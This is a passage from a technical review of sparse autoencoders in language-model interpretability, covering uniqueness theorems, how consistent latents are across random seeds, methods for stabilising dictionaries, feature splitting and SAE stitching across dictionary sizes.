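The undersized SAE had a tenth as many latents as there were features. Its score of 0.75 overstates how well it recovered them, because a latent that can match any of 800 directions will often be close to one by chance. When some groups of features were more common than others, the SAE gave the common groups more than their proportional share of latents and recovered them better.

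Recovery also depends on k. In a test with 40 features, 40 latents and 8 features active at a time, recovery was best when k was also 8. It fell sharply for smaller k and gradually for larger k. Uniqueness can't explain this peak, because the activations had only 8 dimensions. Any 8 independent directions could reconstruct every activation exactly, and the spark condition would have required 16 dimensions. Any recovery must therefore have come from the encoder and the training process.

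### Rivals of a different size

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries with the same number of directions and the same limit on active ones. Peng and colleagues allow both to vary. They suppose that the activations are exact sums of M atomic directions with nonnegative weights, at most K of them active at once. They also assume a stronger form of the spark condition, under which codes that differ substantially can't produce nearly identical activations. Now take a rival dictionary of the same kind, with m directions and at most k active, that also reconstructs every activation exactly. They call the rival efficient if any one of these holds:

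- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

Theorem 1 states that if the activations are rich enough, any efficient alternative dictionary must have the same directions as the atomic dictionary, though perhaps in a different order. So no exact dictionary can use fewer active directions than the atomic one, and an exact dictionary with fewer directions in total must have at least twice as many active on some inputs.

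Data are "rich" if, for any K features, the combinations of strengths with which they occur when no other feature is active do not all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. For example, when K = 2, the pairs of strengths for "tennis" and "England" must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. No real language model can strictly satisfy this condition, because a finite vocabulary and a limited context length allow only finitely many inputs, so richness is an idealisation of very varied data.

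Nine compound latents describe the coloured shapes from the first section more sparsely than six atomic ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the data aren't rich. Every blue square has the same strengths of "blue" and "square", so all blue squares lie on one line and a single direction can describe them. If the two strengths varied independently, blue squares would fill part of a plane and no single direction could describe them all. Richness also requires red and blue to occur together, which never happens here because each shape has only one colour.

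The proof has four steps:

1. Take any K atoms. The rival describes every activation built from them using one of finitely many sets of k directions. Because of richness, one of these sets must span the atoms' entire K-dimensional space.
2. Fewer than K directions can't span a K-dimensional space, so k is at least K.
3. If m = M and k = K, each set of K atoms spans the same space as one set of K rival directions. Two sets that share a single atom have spaces that meet only along that atom's direction. The corresponding rival sets must also share a single direction, and it must be the same one.
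4. Suppose instead that m < M and k < 2K. Link each atom to the rival directions that reconstruct it. Any group of up to 2K atoms has at least as many linked directions as atoms, because the atoms are independent. Any group of up to K atoms has at most 2K − 1 linked directions, because one set of k directions reconstructs them all. A new variant of Hall's marriage theorem, a classical result about pairing, shows that every atom can then have a rival direction of its own. This makes m at least M, which is a contradiction.

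Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions themselves, used AI to prove the final statements, and verified the results in the proof-checking language Lean. They also proved that, for almost every atomic dictionary, a smaller dictionary must sometimes use far more than twice as many directions at once. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the smaller dictionary has 10% fewer directions than the atomic one, it must sometimes use at least 411 at once, however few the atomic one needs.

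Larger exact dictionaries are still possible. For example, adding an unused direction to the atomic dictionary gives one with the same K. More importantly, the theorem assumes that an exact sparse dictionary exists, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take the strength of the conclusion as evidence against that assumption. They develop a separate theory for undersized dictionaries with some error, which is the case that matters for SAEs of different sizes.

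### Allowing for reconstruction error

With any reconstruction error, exact uniqueness is too much to ask, and directions that are independent but almost aligned cause trouble. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a condition that measures how far directions are from being dependent. For some δ below 1, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, this restricted isometry property must hold for all sufficiently sparse codes z. Nelson and colleagues require it only for codes whose latents, for some pair of inputs in the data, are all active on at least one of the two.

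Their theorem concerns two SAEs that meet this condition and reconstruct every activation with an error of length at most ε. In each SAE, the active latents and their values must also vary enough across inputs. For every latent, there must be two inputs that share that active latent and no other. For every pair of latents, there must be two inputs that each activate a different one of the pair and share no active latents. Within each set of active latents, the values must vary in all directions. If ε is small enough and the values give the best possible fit for the chosen latents, the two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign. Both differences shrink to zero as ε does.

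After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean with AI help and found a gap. They had assumed enough variety among inputs that share the same active latents in one SAE, but the proof needed enough variety among inputs that share the same active latents in both SAEs. They fixed the gap with a stronger assumption about how the values spread out.

For activations of length 1 with 40 active latents, the theorem's explicit bound requires every error to be shorter than about 0.007, even in the best case, where the directions are perpendicular. The paper's most accurate SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error length of about 0.38. The theorem therefore identifies what helps uniqueness, but its guarantee does not apply to SAEs like these.

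On artificial data, replacing the standard encoder with a five-step iterative one cut the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001 and raised the average overlap between two runs' active latents from 49% to almost 100%. On Pythia-160M, the same change also reduced the error, but the runs' directions and active latents matched less closely. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main obstacle there.

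They also prove that having the same dictionary doesn't guarantee having the same codes. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore have the same L0 and error but activate entirely different latents on the same input.

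### Parents and children

Hierarchies break uniqueness even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a child feature, such as "jazz", occurs only when its parent, "music", does. Let a be the parent's direction and b the child's. An activation with parent strength 2 and child strength 1 has two equally sparse descriptions:

2a + 1b = 3a + 1(b − a).

| Features present | Dictionary with a and b | Dictionary with a and b − a |
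|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 2a | 2a |
| Parent and child | 2a + 1b | 3a + 1(b − a) |
| Child only | 1b | 1a + 1(b − a) |

Both dictionaries are exact and nonnegative. In the first two rows they also have the same number of active latents, and the latents fire on the same inputs. Only the third row favours the original, because there the alternative needs two latents instead of one, and by assumption that row never occurs. Peng and colleagues give the general form. For parent strength p, child strength c and any λ ≥ 0,

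pa + cb = (p + λc)a + c(b − λa).

The child's direction can change considerably. If a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine similarity between b and b − a is 0.71, just above the usual threshold for a match. Between b and b − 2a it is 0.45, so a latent could fire on exactly the same inputs in two SAEs and still fail the matching test. For hierarchical features, comparing when latents fire is therefore a fairer test than comparing their directions.

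Shifting weight the other way gives 2a + 1b = 0a + 1(b + 2a). This is called feature absorption, and it makes the code sparser because the parent's latent doesn't fire. It is exact only if the parent is always twice as strong as the child when both are present, so it is inexact when the ratio of their strengths varies. Features that always occur together are even harder to identify. If their strengths vary independently, the data determine the plane they span but not the two features' directions within it.

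### Premises that real activations may not meet

Real activations clearly violate some of the premises of these theorems. SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, some features occur only with a parent feature, and some never occur together. The coverage conditions in all these theorems rule out strict hierarchies, because in a strict hierarchy any inputs that share a child feature also share its parent.

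Researchers can't check other premises from the activations alone. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or whether there is a fixed limit on how many are active at once. TopK makes the SAE's codes k-sparse whether or not the underlying features are. Song and colleagues note that researchers can measure reconstruction and round-trip error but can't verify from a finite sample that the data contain a witness set, so they treat agreement between SAEs on real models as empirical evidence rather than a consequence of the theorem.

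Nelson and colleagues' condition on directions is easier to test, because it involves only latents that fire on actual inputs. On Pythia-160M, a penalty for violating the condition reduced their measure of violation from 0.183 to 0.114. But this measure averages over sampled sets of latents, and the theorem depends on the worst set.

A unique best decomposition is useful only if training finds it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses the minimum of a standard SAE's loss, assuming that no two feature directions overlap positively. The true features are the unique minimum when almost every activation contains at most one of them. When more features are active at once, an SAE generally shrinks some and loses others. The half-strength codes for the 120-degree directions are an example of this shrinking.

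## Uniqueness across random seeds

No theorem guarantees that an SAE trained on a language model will find a unique dictionary, so researchers test for uniqueness by training the same SAE more than once, changing only the seed, a number that determines the random initial weights. If the activations determine the features, each run should produce the same dictionary. In practice the dictionaries partly differ, and studies disagree about how much.

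### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,041 in another, and any comparison must first pair them. The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour, the latent in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity. This is fast, but several latents can have the same nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

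Suppose each run has two latents, with these similarities:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| a2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The nearest neighbour of both a1 and a2 is b1, so the average similarity is 0.875 and both latents pass the usual threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, because the total similarity is 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15, compared with 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 for the other pairing. The average is then 0.575, and only one latent passes. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't show that the second run has only one latent similar to a1 and a2.

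On real SAEs, the choice of matching method matters little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a 98% overlap between the latents matched by the two methods. But the Hungarian algorithm is much slower. Song and colleagues needed a few hours to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents with it.

Researchers then summarise the pairs by either counting matches or averaging similarities. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) count matches. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions, and count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7.

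Song and colleagues average instead, as they did on artificial data. For dictionaries A and A′ with n latents each, their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient is

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|,

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The score is 1 if the dictionaries contain the same directions in any order. It uses only decoder directions, and because of the absolute value it also counts opposite directions as a perfect match. That is generous for SAEs whose latents can't take negative values.

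### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. All the runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but two runs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Most pairs of latents were either close matches or nearly unrelated, so a threshold is a reasonable way to separate them.

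Paulo and Belrose then compared nine runs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in one run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match each time, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have gone unmatched. So some latents recur reliably while others hardly ever do. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls towards zero. Some latents would therefore probably remain unmatched even with more runs.

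SAEs trained with different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their latents when the dictionary was larger or k was higher, and a larger fraction when training was longer. These trends are evidence against feature absorption as the main cause of the differences between seeds, because absorption gets worse with longer training and lower L0, and both increased the overlap. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies had reported over 90% agreement on GPT-2, but with smaller ReLU SAEs.

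Many unmatched latents had good descriptions, although latents that recurred in more runs had higher-scoring descriptions on average. One unmatched latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about short groups of characters. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds, which is evidence against completeness as well as uniqueness. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not a universal list of the model's features.

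### A mean of 0.80 and a match rate of 30%

Song and colleagues argue that high consistency is attainable. They trained seven kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens, and on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents. TopK SAEs had the highest PW-MCC, 0.82 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma. These are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each kind of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC.

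A mean similarity of 0.80 doesn't imply that 80% of latents match. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass the 0.7 threshold. If 34% of pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity just below 0.7, the mean would also be 0.80, but only 34% would pass. Conversely, a match rate of 30% is compatible with any mean from 0.21 to 0.79.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which the measures diverge. It compares an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, varying the amount of data instead of the seed. The mean similarity of matched decoder directions was 0.454, and matching by encoder gave the same counterpart as matching by decoder for 67% of latents. But only 2.2% of latents were shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

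The choice of measure explains only part of the gap between the two seed studies. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, similarity averaged 0.72 where the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 where they did not, so the overall mean was below 0.72. Song and colleagues reported a mean of 0.82 for their TopK SAEs. Since 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, that mean requires at least about 47% of all pairs to exceed 0.7.

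Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia had half as many latents and a k of 20, selected for consistency. Paulo and Belrose found that a smaller dictionary and a lower k both increase agreement. Song and colleagues' SAEs also decomposed the residual stream instead of an MLP's output, but they were trained on far fewer tokens, which should have reduced agreement.

The studies still disagree about activation functions. Gerasimov and colleagues add a third comparison, on GPT-2. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of other runs. The first two columns of numbers below are Song and colleagues' PW-MCC scores, and the last is the share of latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found stable at an L0 of about 60.

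| SAE design | Pythia-160M, PW-MCC | Gemma 2 2B, PW-MCC | GPT-2, stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 | not tested |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% |

The ReLU design is the least consistent across seeds in Song and colleagues' experiments but the most consistent in Gerasimov and colleagues'. Dead latents may explain part of this disagreement, because their directions can stay close to their random starting points and so match nothing in another run. If a third of the latents were dead and had a similarity of 0.1, and the rest matched at 0.9, the mean similarity would be 0.63. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many dead or almost unused latents, while their TopK SAEs had few. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that Paulo and Belrose suggested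 this explanation themselves during peer review. Nobody has tested it by comparing only the live latents of both designs under one training recipe.

The L1 penalty probably also has a real stabilising effect, since adding it made the most important latents recur in Delisle and Tan's experiments.

### Which features recur

To estimate how often each individual feature recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, a k of 64 and a billion training tokens, and only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7:

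reappearance rate = (number of other runs with a match) / 95.

The mean rate was about 0.75. Roughly half the latents were stable, and 8 to 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5% of the other runs. Relatively few were in the middle. With longer training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Stable latents contributed much more to reconstruction and next-token prediction than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of latents to zero and measured the effect on explained variance and on the model's next-token loss. Because unstable latents fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable group still reduced explained variance and raised the loss much less. This also suggests that unstable latents vary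 across seeds because training only weakly constrains the direction of a latent that barely changes the reconstruction error.

Unstable latents often fired on particular letter sequences, such as "Tro" at the start of a word or "cran" anywhere in one, while stable latents more often fired on phrases and constructions, such as "so as to" and "no longer". Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could classify latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

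Song and colleagues found a similar pattern for frequency. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia, the mean similarity of matched pairs rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents were the least likely to have a match, but a significant number of their unmatched latents fired more often than those that matched in every run.

### Different directions in the same subspace

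Two runs can represent the same part of the activation space without sharing a single direction. Suppose one run has latents along the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has latents along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The directions within each set are perpendicular to each other, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the match rate is zero.

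Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. For one run, they found the subspace that captured most of the variance in the unstable latents' decoder directions. This subspace captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those of the original run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run also worked about equally well in another. The individual unstable directions therefore vary between runs but lie in largely the same region.

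However, this region's effective dimension was 59 to 65% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so finding the same region in two runs is much weaker evidence than finding the same three-dimensional space would be.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that a shared subspace can cause instability. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions, 20 confined to one plane, and eight active at a time. The 80 general features recurred in nearly every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these features violate the spark condition. The learned latents still recovered the plane much better than chance.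 Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that shared subspaces account for every unstable latent in a real model. Features that form curves instead of single directions could have a similar effect.

### Making dictionaries more stable

One way to make latents more stable across seeds is to return to ReLU and an L1 penalty. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, this left fewer than 1% of latents unstable but made reconstruction worse. At an L0 of about 60, the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, while the TopK SAE explained 89%. Lowering k also made TopK SAEs more stable but less accurate at reconstruction. JumpReLU balanced stability and reconstruction better, with 88% of the variance explained and 3.4% of latents unstable.

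Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict the dictionary itself. With one decoder direction per row, the dictionary is

D = WC + Λ.

The rows of C are fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters of activations. Each row of W contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of reference points. The optional term Λ lets each dictionary row lie up to a distance δ from that average. Fel and colleagues reported that constraining dictionaries in this way made them more stable.

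Brzozowski and Chung argue that the stability came from the starting point. In the original experiments, every run of the stable method started with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, whereas the ordinary SAEs started with different random dictionaries. They therefore also started an ordinary TopK SAE from the shared dictionary. In their results for Pythia-160M, the distance is 1 minus the mean similarity of matched directions.

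| SAE | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, different random starts | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 91% |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed activations much better. The stability ranking was the same in a vision model. In a separate test, Brzozowski and Chung started archetypal runs from different random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the distance between these runs, measured by nearest-neighbour matching, had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance between ordinary TopK runs had fallen to 0.17. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence between runs, at least with the settings used, which they did not vary.

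They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start far apart move towards the same solution. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features. The distinction also matters for published SAEs such as Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which could make features match between layers more often than they otherwise would.

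Cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement too. If activations lie far from the origin, all the cluster centres point roughly towards the mean activation. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity between different centres was 0.36, and it fell to almost zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean.

Other methods change the training objective. Mutual feature regularisation (Marks et al., 2024) trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Because the objective rewards agreement, agreement between those SAEs is no longer independent evidence that the features are real.

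Weight regularisation needs only one SAE. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ_w(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²).

Their decoder directions have a fixed length, so in practice the penalty affects only the encoder. On Pythia-70M, it raised the strictly shared portion of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. But it also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 when k was 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their results with those of an ordinary SAE of that size.

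They also tested steering by adding a latent's direction to the activations and checking whether the generated text changed as the latent's description predicted. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, this rate counts only latents with a valid description, and 115 of the 300 they sampled from the regularised SAE had none. Counting those as failures lowers its rate to 8%.

Two newer methods change the encoder. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, ties each encoder vector to its decoder direction by requiring their dot product to be 1. On Gemma 2 2B, this made TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents more similar across seeds throughout training. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), by Choi, Lim and colleagues, replaces the encoder with a search for the best code for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, dictionary consistency was 17.6% higher and code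 consistency 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs. The advantage over the best of the six must be smaller, and the search is slower than a one-pass encoder. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, however, iterative encoding made runs agree less.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several runs by pooling the decoder directions of independently trained SAEs and removing near-duplicates. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that recurred most often and trained it for only about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its latents' descriptions scored higher (0.85 against 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change a classifier's behaviour. An SAE built from the least common directions did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same short time.

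The main drawback of pooling is the compute needed to train the source SAEs, which is about ten times as much for a pool of ten as for one. The final training also made some of the chosen features less reproducible, evidently by moving them towards directions that improved the reconstruction but recurred less often. Some instability may therefore help reconstruct activations accurately.

### Stability and faithfulness

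If a feature recurs across random seeds, the data and the training objective determine it, rather than one run's starting point. Automated interpretation cannot establish this. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had accurate descriptions, but the share that was stable across seeds fell sharply. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one where description scores did not.

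However, stability doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness. Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still produce plausible but unfaithful explanations. In Olah's toy model, for example, the incentive to learn the memorising latent is the same for every seed, so many runs could learn it and give the same wrong account of how the model computes its answer. The masking test can't rule this out, because it measures how much a latent contributes to the output, not whether the model computes that contribution the way the latent does.

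Instability also does not show that a feature is false. A rare feature may be real but affect the average error too little for training to determine its direction. Song and colleagues point out that judging features by consistency could lead researchers to overlook uncommon behaviours and low-resource languages. When different seeds yield the same subspace but different directions within it, a finding about one latent may fail to replicate even though a finding about the whole subspace would hold.

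## How features change with dictionary size and training data

Besides the seed, researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has and what text to train it on. A canonical set of features shouldn't depend on either choice. It should also be complete, with a latent for every feature the network represents.

Nobody has shown that any dictionary for a language model is complete. Shi and colleagues point out that dictionary size is a hyperparameter, distinct from the unknown number of features. Very large dictionaries still have gaps. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

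A sparse autoencoder with as many latents as there are true features can still fail to recover them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with 256 known features, and no run recovered them all. In one setting with 256 latents, an average of 0.1% of the features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Doubling the number of latents raised this to 3.6%.

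The extra latents in a larger dictionary can divide the smaller dictionary's latents into narrower ones or represent features that the smaller dictionary lacked. If growth mostly adds missing features, larger dictionaries should approach a complete set of features, but if it mostly divides existing latents, there may be no natural size at which to stop.

### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small model. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three: one that fired mainly on letters in base64 strings, one on digits, and one on strings that encoded ordinary text. When several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent like this, it is called feature splitting.

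The new latents reflected real differences in what the model predicted. The tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The digit latent therefore raised the probability of digits much less than the letter latent did. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, the exact dictionary size would matter less.

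*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why hierarchies tend to split. Features don't mix if, while any one of them is off, the others still reach their extreme values. A parent and child fail this condition. For example, "dog" is always off when "animal" is off, so the data contain no examples of "dog" varying without "animal".

### Stitching two dictionaries together

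Larger dictionaries also learn features that don't come from splitting. For example, Anthropic's larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish new information from finer versions of old information. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error.

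Suppose an activation is *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are perpendicular directions of length 1. The smaller SAE has a latent for *a* but none for *b*, so it reconstructs the activation as *a*, with a squared error of 1.

1. Insert the larger SAE's latent for b. The reconstruction becomes a + b and the error falls to 0. This is a novel latent, because it supplies something that was missing.
2. Insert the larger SAE's latent for a instead. The reconstruction becomes 2a and the error rises to 2. This is a reconstruction latent, because it repeats what the smaller SAE already has.
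3. Keep that latent but remove the smaller SAE's own latent for a. The reconstruction is a again and the error returns to 1, so the two latents are interchangeable.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity as a shortcut. They call a latent with direction d in the larger SAE novel if

max cos(d, d′) < θ,

where the maximum is over all directions d′ in the smaller SAE. They chose θ by inserting latents one at a time and seeing at what similarity the error tended to start rising. It was 0.7 for eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768.

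Reconstruction latents are swapped in connected groups, which are formed by linking each pair of latents across the two SAEs whose similarity exceeds θ. In the base64 example, the three narrower latents would replace the broad latent in the smaller SAE in a single step.

Leask and colleagues gradually turned the GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents into the one with 1,536 by first adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. They continued in the same way up to 12,288 latents. Adding novel latents raised L0. Swapping groups lowered it on average, because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. In the main results, reconstruction error fell on average in both stages, although an appendix describes individual swaps as generally raising it.

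### What the novel latents show

In the first of these steps, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents were novel. One fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's mean squared error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 on text where this latent was active and by 0.48 where it was inactive. On average across all 657 novel latents, the gap was also larger where the latent was active.

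Adding all the novel latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error (2.22 against 2.72), so missing information accounted for roughly half of the difference. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete as well as coarse.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the novel latents, because 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size. The count of 657 is weaker evidence than the fall in error, because it can include latents that only combine directions the smaller SAE already has. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would be counted as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three.

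Stitching can show that the smaller of two dictionaries is incomplete, but not that every dictionary is. Still, the GPT-2 series gives no sign that dictionaries become complete at some size. The first doubling reduced the error by 18%, and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, still reduced it by 6%. L0 was between 42 and 44 for every SAE with at least 3,072 latents, so the later gains did not come from activating more latents.

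Leask and colleagues also found that some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had combined them. They conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set of features, and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. They also tested how accurately the best single latent in each SAE identified a concept, and the SAE size that did best varied by dataset.

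### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. Besides their uniqueness theorem for exact dictionaries, they prove a recovery principle for dictionaries that are too small and have some error. As such a dictionary grows, it recovers more of the atomic features, starting with the most common.

Number the M atomic features from most to least common, and let p(i) be the probability that feature i is active on an input. For a dictionary with m latents, the tail mass is the total prevalence of all the features after the first m:

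T(m) = p(m+1) + p(m+2) + ... + p(M).

The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers feature i if

p(i) ≥ C · T(m).

The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the right direction and that a latent fires on nearly the right inputs.

The guarantee covers far fewer features than there are latents. If the prevalence of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the tail mass for 10,000 latents is proportional to about 1/10,000, and the condition holds up to i = 100/√C. Even if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee only the 100 most common features, and doubling that number would take four times as many latents. If prevalence falls more slowly than 1/i, there may be no useful guarantee.

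The proof starts from a simple dictionary that keeps the m most common features and drops the rest, the tail. Its error is at most a constant times the tail mass, so any nearly optimal dictionary must also have a small error. If feature i is common compared with the tail, a dictionary that badly reconstructed most of the inputs containing i would have too large an error to be nearly optimal. For each well-reconstructed combination of features, some set of latents must span almost the same space as those features. The proof then isolates the direction of feature i by intersecting the spaces that share it, as in the proofs for exact dictionaries.

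The theorem also assumes that every input has exactly K active features, that the SAE's k equals K, and that no feature is always active when another is. A separate version for parent and child features guarantees that latents fire on the right inputs, but not that they have the original directions, because a hierarchy leaves the child's direction undetermined.

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

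1. Many latents in a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both datasets.
3. Sufficiently large SAEs recover both parent and child features, including parents that disappeared at intermediate sizes.

### Latents that persist in larger dictionaries

They tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, here of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions, for uses such as search. They embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They increased k from 32 to 64 and then 128 as the SAEs got larger.

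A latent is persistent if it has a match in every larger SAE. These matches are one-to-one within each comparison and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the share of persistent latents at three sizes. Its second column shows how many Gemini latents had a match in a second SAE of the same size with a different seed.

| Latents | Gemini, same size and new seed | Gemini, persistent | Nemotron, persistent |
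|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs therefore persisted in all five larger SAEs. Very few would have if enlarging an SAE only split its latents. When Peng and colleagues compared the inputs on which latents fired instead of their directions, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. The 4,096-latent SAEs had the highest persistence of the three sizes in the table. At 32,768 latents, fewer than half persisted, even though they needed matches in only two larger SAEs.

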